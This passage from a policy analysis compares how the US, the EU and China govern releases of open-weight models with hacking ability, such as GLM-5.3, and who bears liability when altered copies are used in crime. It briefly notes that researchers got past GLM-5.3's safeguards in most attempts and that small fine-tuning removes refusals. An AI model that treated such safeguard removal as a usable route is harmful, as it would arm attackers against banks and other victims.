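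Tse and colleagues recommend considering four things together when deciding whether to release a model: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model is too dangerous to release when the first three outweigh society's ability to cope. The same model could therefore become acceptable a year later as defences improve. But released weights are available in every country at once, and defences vary greatly between countries. The developer would have to wait until the least prepared countries could cope, or accept that they may suffer more.

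### How each proposal would have treated GLM-5.3

| Proposal | Condition for publishing weights | Likely decision on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | None, unless the risk is unacceptable and cheaper measures would not reduce it | Publish |
| Amodei | Mandatory safety testing before release | Wait for the tests, with the result uncertain |
| De Gregorio | Controls on specific high-risk abilities | Publish a version without the exploit-building ability, if possible |
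| Özcan and colleagues | Credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated | Limit access to verified users |
| Tse and colleagues | Acceptable risk from the model and from altered copies | Staged release, then publication only if altered copies met the condition |

Amodei does not specify in his statement what test result would be bad enough to stop a release. Even so, required testing before release would probably have kept Z.ai from publishing the weights until at least 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment. That assumes Z.ai had to comply, which a purely American rule could not ensure.

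De Gregorio's approach may have been more practical for GLM-5.3 than for most models, because Z.ai's extra training included tasks that rewarded finding flaws. The company could have left those tasks out of the public version's training and offered the version trained on them only as a monitored service. It is unclear how much this would have helped, because better general programming skills might also have improved the model's hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws but did not intend such a large gain in its ability to exploit them.

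Özcan and colleagues would probably have been the strictest. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their attempts, and two weeks was only long enough to repair some of the software at risk. That falls well short of credible evidence that the risks were under control.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most revealing test because Z.ai helped write it. It sorts models by risk into green, yellow and red zones, and its praise for GLM-5.3's staged release fits the yellow zone.

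But Z.ai then published the full weights. The framework reserves this for the green zone, where even altered copies pose an acceptable risk. Z.ai's safeguards could not have met that condition, since altered copies don't have them. The company would have had to show that GLM-5.3 could not cause unacceptable harm without safeguards, or that defenders had already repaired enough flaws to cope with it. The flaws its partners confirmed give some support to the second argument, but a count of flaws does not show how many people had installed the repairs.

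## How the United States, the European Union and China treat open weights

The framework that Z.ai helped write is voluntary, so the company could publish GLM-5.3 without meeting the framework's conditions. In August 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China required a licence to publish a model because of its hacking ability. All three have rules that affect open weights, but lawmakers wrote most of them for other purposes, such as protecting copyright, keeping technology at home or slowing a rival.

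### Federal policy in the United States

The Commerce Department studied whether to restrict open weights in 2024, on President Biden's instructions. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and restrict open weights only if later evidence supported doing so.

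In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a binding rule on weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights because American export law generally doesn't cover published information, so a company that needed a licence to send weights to a foreign customer could have published them without one. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

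President Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 went further than the 2024 advice and promoted open models, partly to make American ones the world's standard. It left developers to decide whether to release a model openly. It also called for the government's testing centre, CAISI, to assess advanced models for security risks.

Mythos Preview and similar models prompted a more cautious order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for agencies to design this scheme.

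The sequence suits a closed model, because the developer can limit access to the partners for as long as it likes. It helps with an open model only if the developer chooses a staged release, and the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and publication. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models.

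That limit does not cover the government's other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to the models. If the weights had been public, the department would have had no one to order to cut off access.

The order's firmer instructions concern defence, which is useful no matter which model an attacker uses. Agencies had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

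### State laws and the size of a model

California came closest to holding developers responsible for what others do with their weights when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. This duty would have covered modified copies, unless someone had added a very large amount of further training. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down the model, but only the copies they controlled.

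Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

His objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations but replaces the duty of care with disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. The law does not forbid a dangerous release, but a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million.

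Few open releases seem likely to reach the threshold. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model with 2.1 million chip-hours. At 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the most such a chip can do at the precision commonly used for training, that comes to

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

or about a thirteenth of the threshold. Some open-weight developers may also earn too little for the stricter duties. Z.ai's prospectus reported revenue of about $43 million for 2024, so it would have had to grow more than elevenfold to qualify.

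SB 53 also sets a high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Most of the crimes in the earlier cases would fall far short of this standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit of an open-weight model is most useful before release, but an annual audit may come after several releases.

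Congress could still override some of these laws. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily pre-empt certain state rules on AI.

### American limits on Chinese models

The US government has done more to control who uses Chinese models than who publishes weights. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, though agencies can request exceptions. The order does not affect private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly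 opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory.

More proposals followed the November elections. The Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped this would reduce the use of Chinese models without formally restricting it, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

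On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They added that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The main headings of their recommendations cover building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information on threats, punishing developers that copy American models, and working with allies. The chairmen are Republicans, but Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and will decide what becomes of the report.

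Most of these measures address espionage and dependence on China. They do little about crime, because an agency that deletes DeepSeek is no safer from criminals who use it. The Entity List restricts American exports to the companies on it, but it does not stop them from publishing models. Z.ai was already on the list, under its former name Zhipu, when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off adding DeepSeek in June to avoid friction with Beijing.

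Limits on chips could have more effect on criminals, but only on the models they can download in the future. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this gap is expected to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all access to computing abroad. A longer gap would give defenders more time, but it would also make honest users wait longer for new models.

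### The European Union's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider is whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market, including by offering its weights for download, wherever they are based. Providers must give technical documentation to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

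Article 53 exempts open models from the two documentation duties, but not from the rules on copyright and training material. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require large users to negotiate separate terms. The House committees found that some Chinese developers have begun adding such terms, so models with these terms may lose the exemption even though anyone can download them.

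A developer loses the exemption when its model poses "systemic risk", and the Act's recitals list offensive cyber capabilities among such risks. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The recitals also mention release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails, so a developer that tested its model only with the guardrails in place would have a weak case that it had done enough.

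The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. A common estimate of the total is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Suppose one uses 40 billion and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The total is 7.2 × 10^24, which is below the line. (These numbers are invented, but realistic for a large open model.) The Commission can still designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its reach, but someone has to notice the danger first, and the weights may be public by then.

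Altering a model can bring new duties, but rarely for the people most likely to do it. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. In the example, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10^24 calculations. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which is more than enough to remove refusals, takes about 2.4 × 10^19, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The rule sensibly spares small businesses that adapt a model for their own use, but it also spares the publisher of an uncensored copy. The original developer does not become the provider of the modification either.

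Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model, though for open weights this would remove only the official download and some public copies.

A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. These warnings help legitimate users, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model, but criminals can ignore them.

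### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry took comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

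*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation. Foreigners can keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because the technology stays in China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. Open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let a company export almost as soon as it files. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt.

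The controls would therefore apply to open weights only when a developer first publishes them. After that, the exemption lets anyone pass them on. But an automatic licence would be granted without checking whether the model is dangerous.

A large model would need a licence if it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the limit on weights, while DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but is capable enough to be in the top ten. All three have published weights, so 荣 expects the rules not to affect the versions already released.

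Two other entries on the list come closer to regulating hacking than anything in American or European law on releases. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can do both. A Chinese developer may be unable to publish its best hacking model if officials apply the entries to general models, but open releases will continue much as before if the entries cover only specialised tools. The ministry's promise of automatic licences for open source suggests that officials will apply them narrowly.

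The first approvals were announced on 22 October, six days after the proposal. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Both companies' models had long been available abroad, so registration mainly gives Beijing a record of who exports what and a means to be stricter later. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

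China's domestic rules focus on services. The *Interim Measures* of 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether their models are open or closed. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous abilities. China also has voluntary standards, including one for open-source licences and a draft for platforms that share models, according to the newsletter China Policy. Tse and colleagues say that a national standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to set clearer rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses.

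### One model, four countries

The House committees' foreword describes a case that shows why these rules have to work across borders. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese open-source security testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

In a hypothetical attack of the same kind, a company in China publishes the weights of the model in the earlier calculation under the MIT licence on Hugging Face, in the United States. A hobbyist in France removes the refusals and posts the altered copy. A criminal in a fourth country downloads it, runs it privately and steals money from a German bank. Stanford HAI notes that downloaded Chinese models run outside the developer's app or programming interface, so the company in China sees none of this.

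| Who | Duty before release | Duty after release | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in China | Registration or an automatic licence, if the technology is on China's list; a copyright policy and training summary for the EU | Safety duties in the EU only if the Commission designates the model | China's commerce ministry; the European Commission |
| Hobbyist in France | None under the AI Act, because the alteration is too small | None under the AI Act | Police, if the copy was meant for crime |
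| Hugging Face | None under these AI laws | In the EU, to act on valid reports of illegal content | European regulators of online platforms |
| Criminal | Not to break into computers, with or without AI | The same | Police and prosecutors where they can reach the criminal |

The United States imposes almost no further obligations on the developer, because the federal scheme is voluntary and the model is too small for California's SB 53. That law would cover a larger model if the developer offered it in California, but the state's attorney general would have to collect any fine from a company that may have no office or assets there.

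The European Commission has more leverage. A foreign provider that doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption must appoint a representative in the EU, and a company that sells services to European customers could lose that business. If the Commission had designated the model before its release, the developer would have had to assess what an altered copy could do, and might have delayed releasing the weights or published a weaker version. After the theft, the developer would have to report the incident if it was serious enough, but it would first have to learn that its model was involved.

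The Chinese government could restrict open-weight releases most directly, since it can refuse a Chinese company permission to export. But under the draft, permission is automatic for open-source releases, and the government has a reason to keep that provision because it wants Chinese models used worldwide.

The bank might sue the developer instead. China's Supreme People's Court has advised that the provider of software-based generative AI is liable for harm only if it is also at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The bank could more easily show fault in a developer that published a strong hacking model without testing it than in one that had tested altered copies and found little danger. It would also have to show which model the attacker used. A new EU directive that treats software as a product provides compensation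 only to individuals, and it exempts free software supplied outside a business.

### What criminal law can reach

The thief has broken the law in almost every country involved, whether they used an open model, a closed one or none. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. The order cites existing statutes on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The American hacking statute also covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, so a criminal can break it without entering the country. Arresting someone abroad can be difficult. China and the United States, for example, have no extradition treaty, and hackers who work for a government can usually count on its protection.

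People who supply hacking tools may also face criminal charges. A 2013 EU directive makes it an offence to distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if the distributor intends others to commit crimes with it. Article 285 of China's criminal law prohibits supplying tools made specifically for breaking into computers, and supplying other tools to someone the supplier knows is breaking into computers. US federal law has no equally general offence, so prosecutors would more likely charge a supplier with conspiracy or with aiding a particular crime.

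Liability under these laws depends on purpose and knowledge. Z.ai built a general model and offered it to defenders, so it would be hard to prosecute. The French hobbyist is probably safe too, if he removed refusals for research or fiction. A publisher who advertises a copy of GLM-5.3 with a sample of working ransomware takes a much greater risk. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a file of weights counts as a program, and whether he meant to sell it to a thief or a security tester.

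Prosecutors lose a source of evidence when an attacker runs an open model on his own machine. Police with a warrant can ask a provider for records like those that helped Anthropic identify two student hackers. Without a provider, the best evidence of what the attacker asked the model to do is on his machine, and investigators have to find and seize it before he wipes it.
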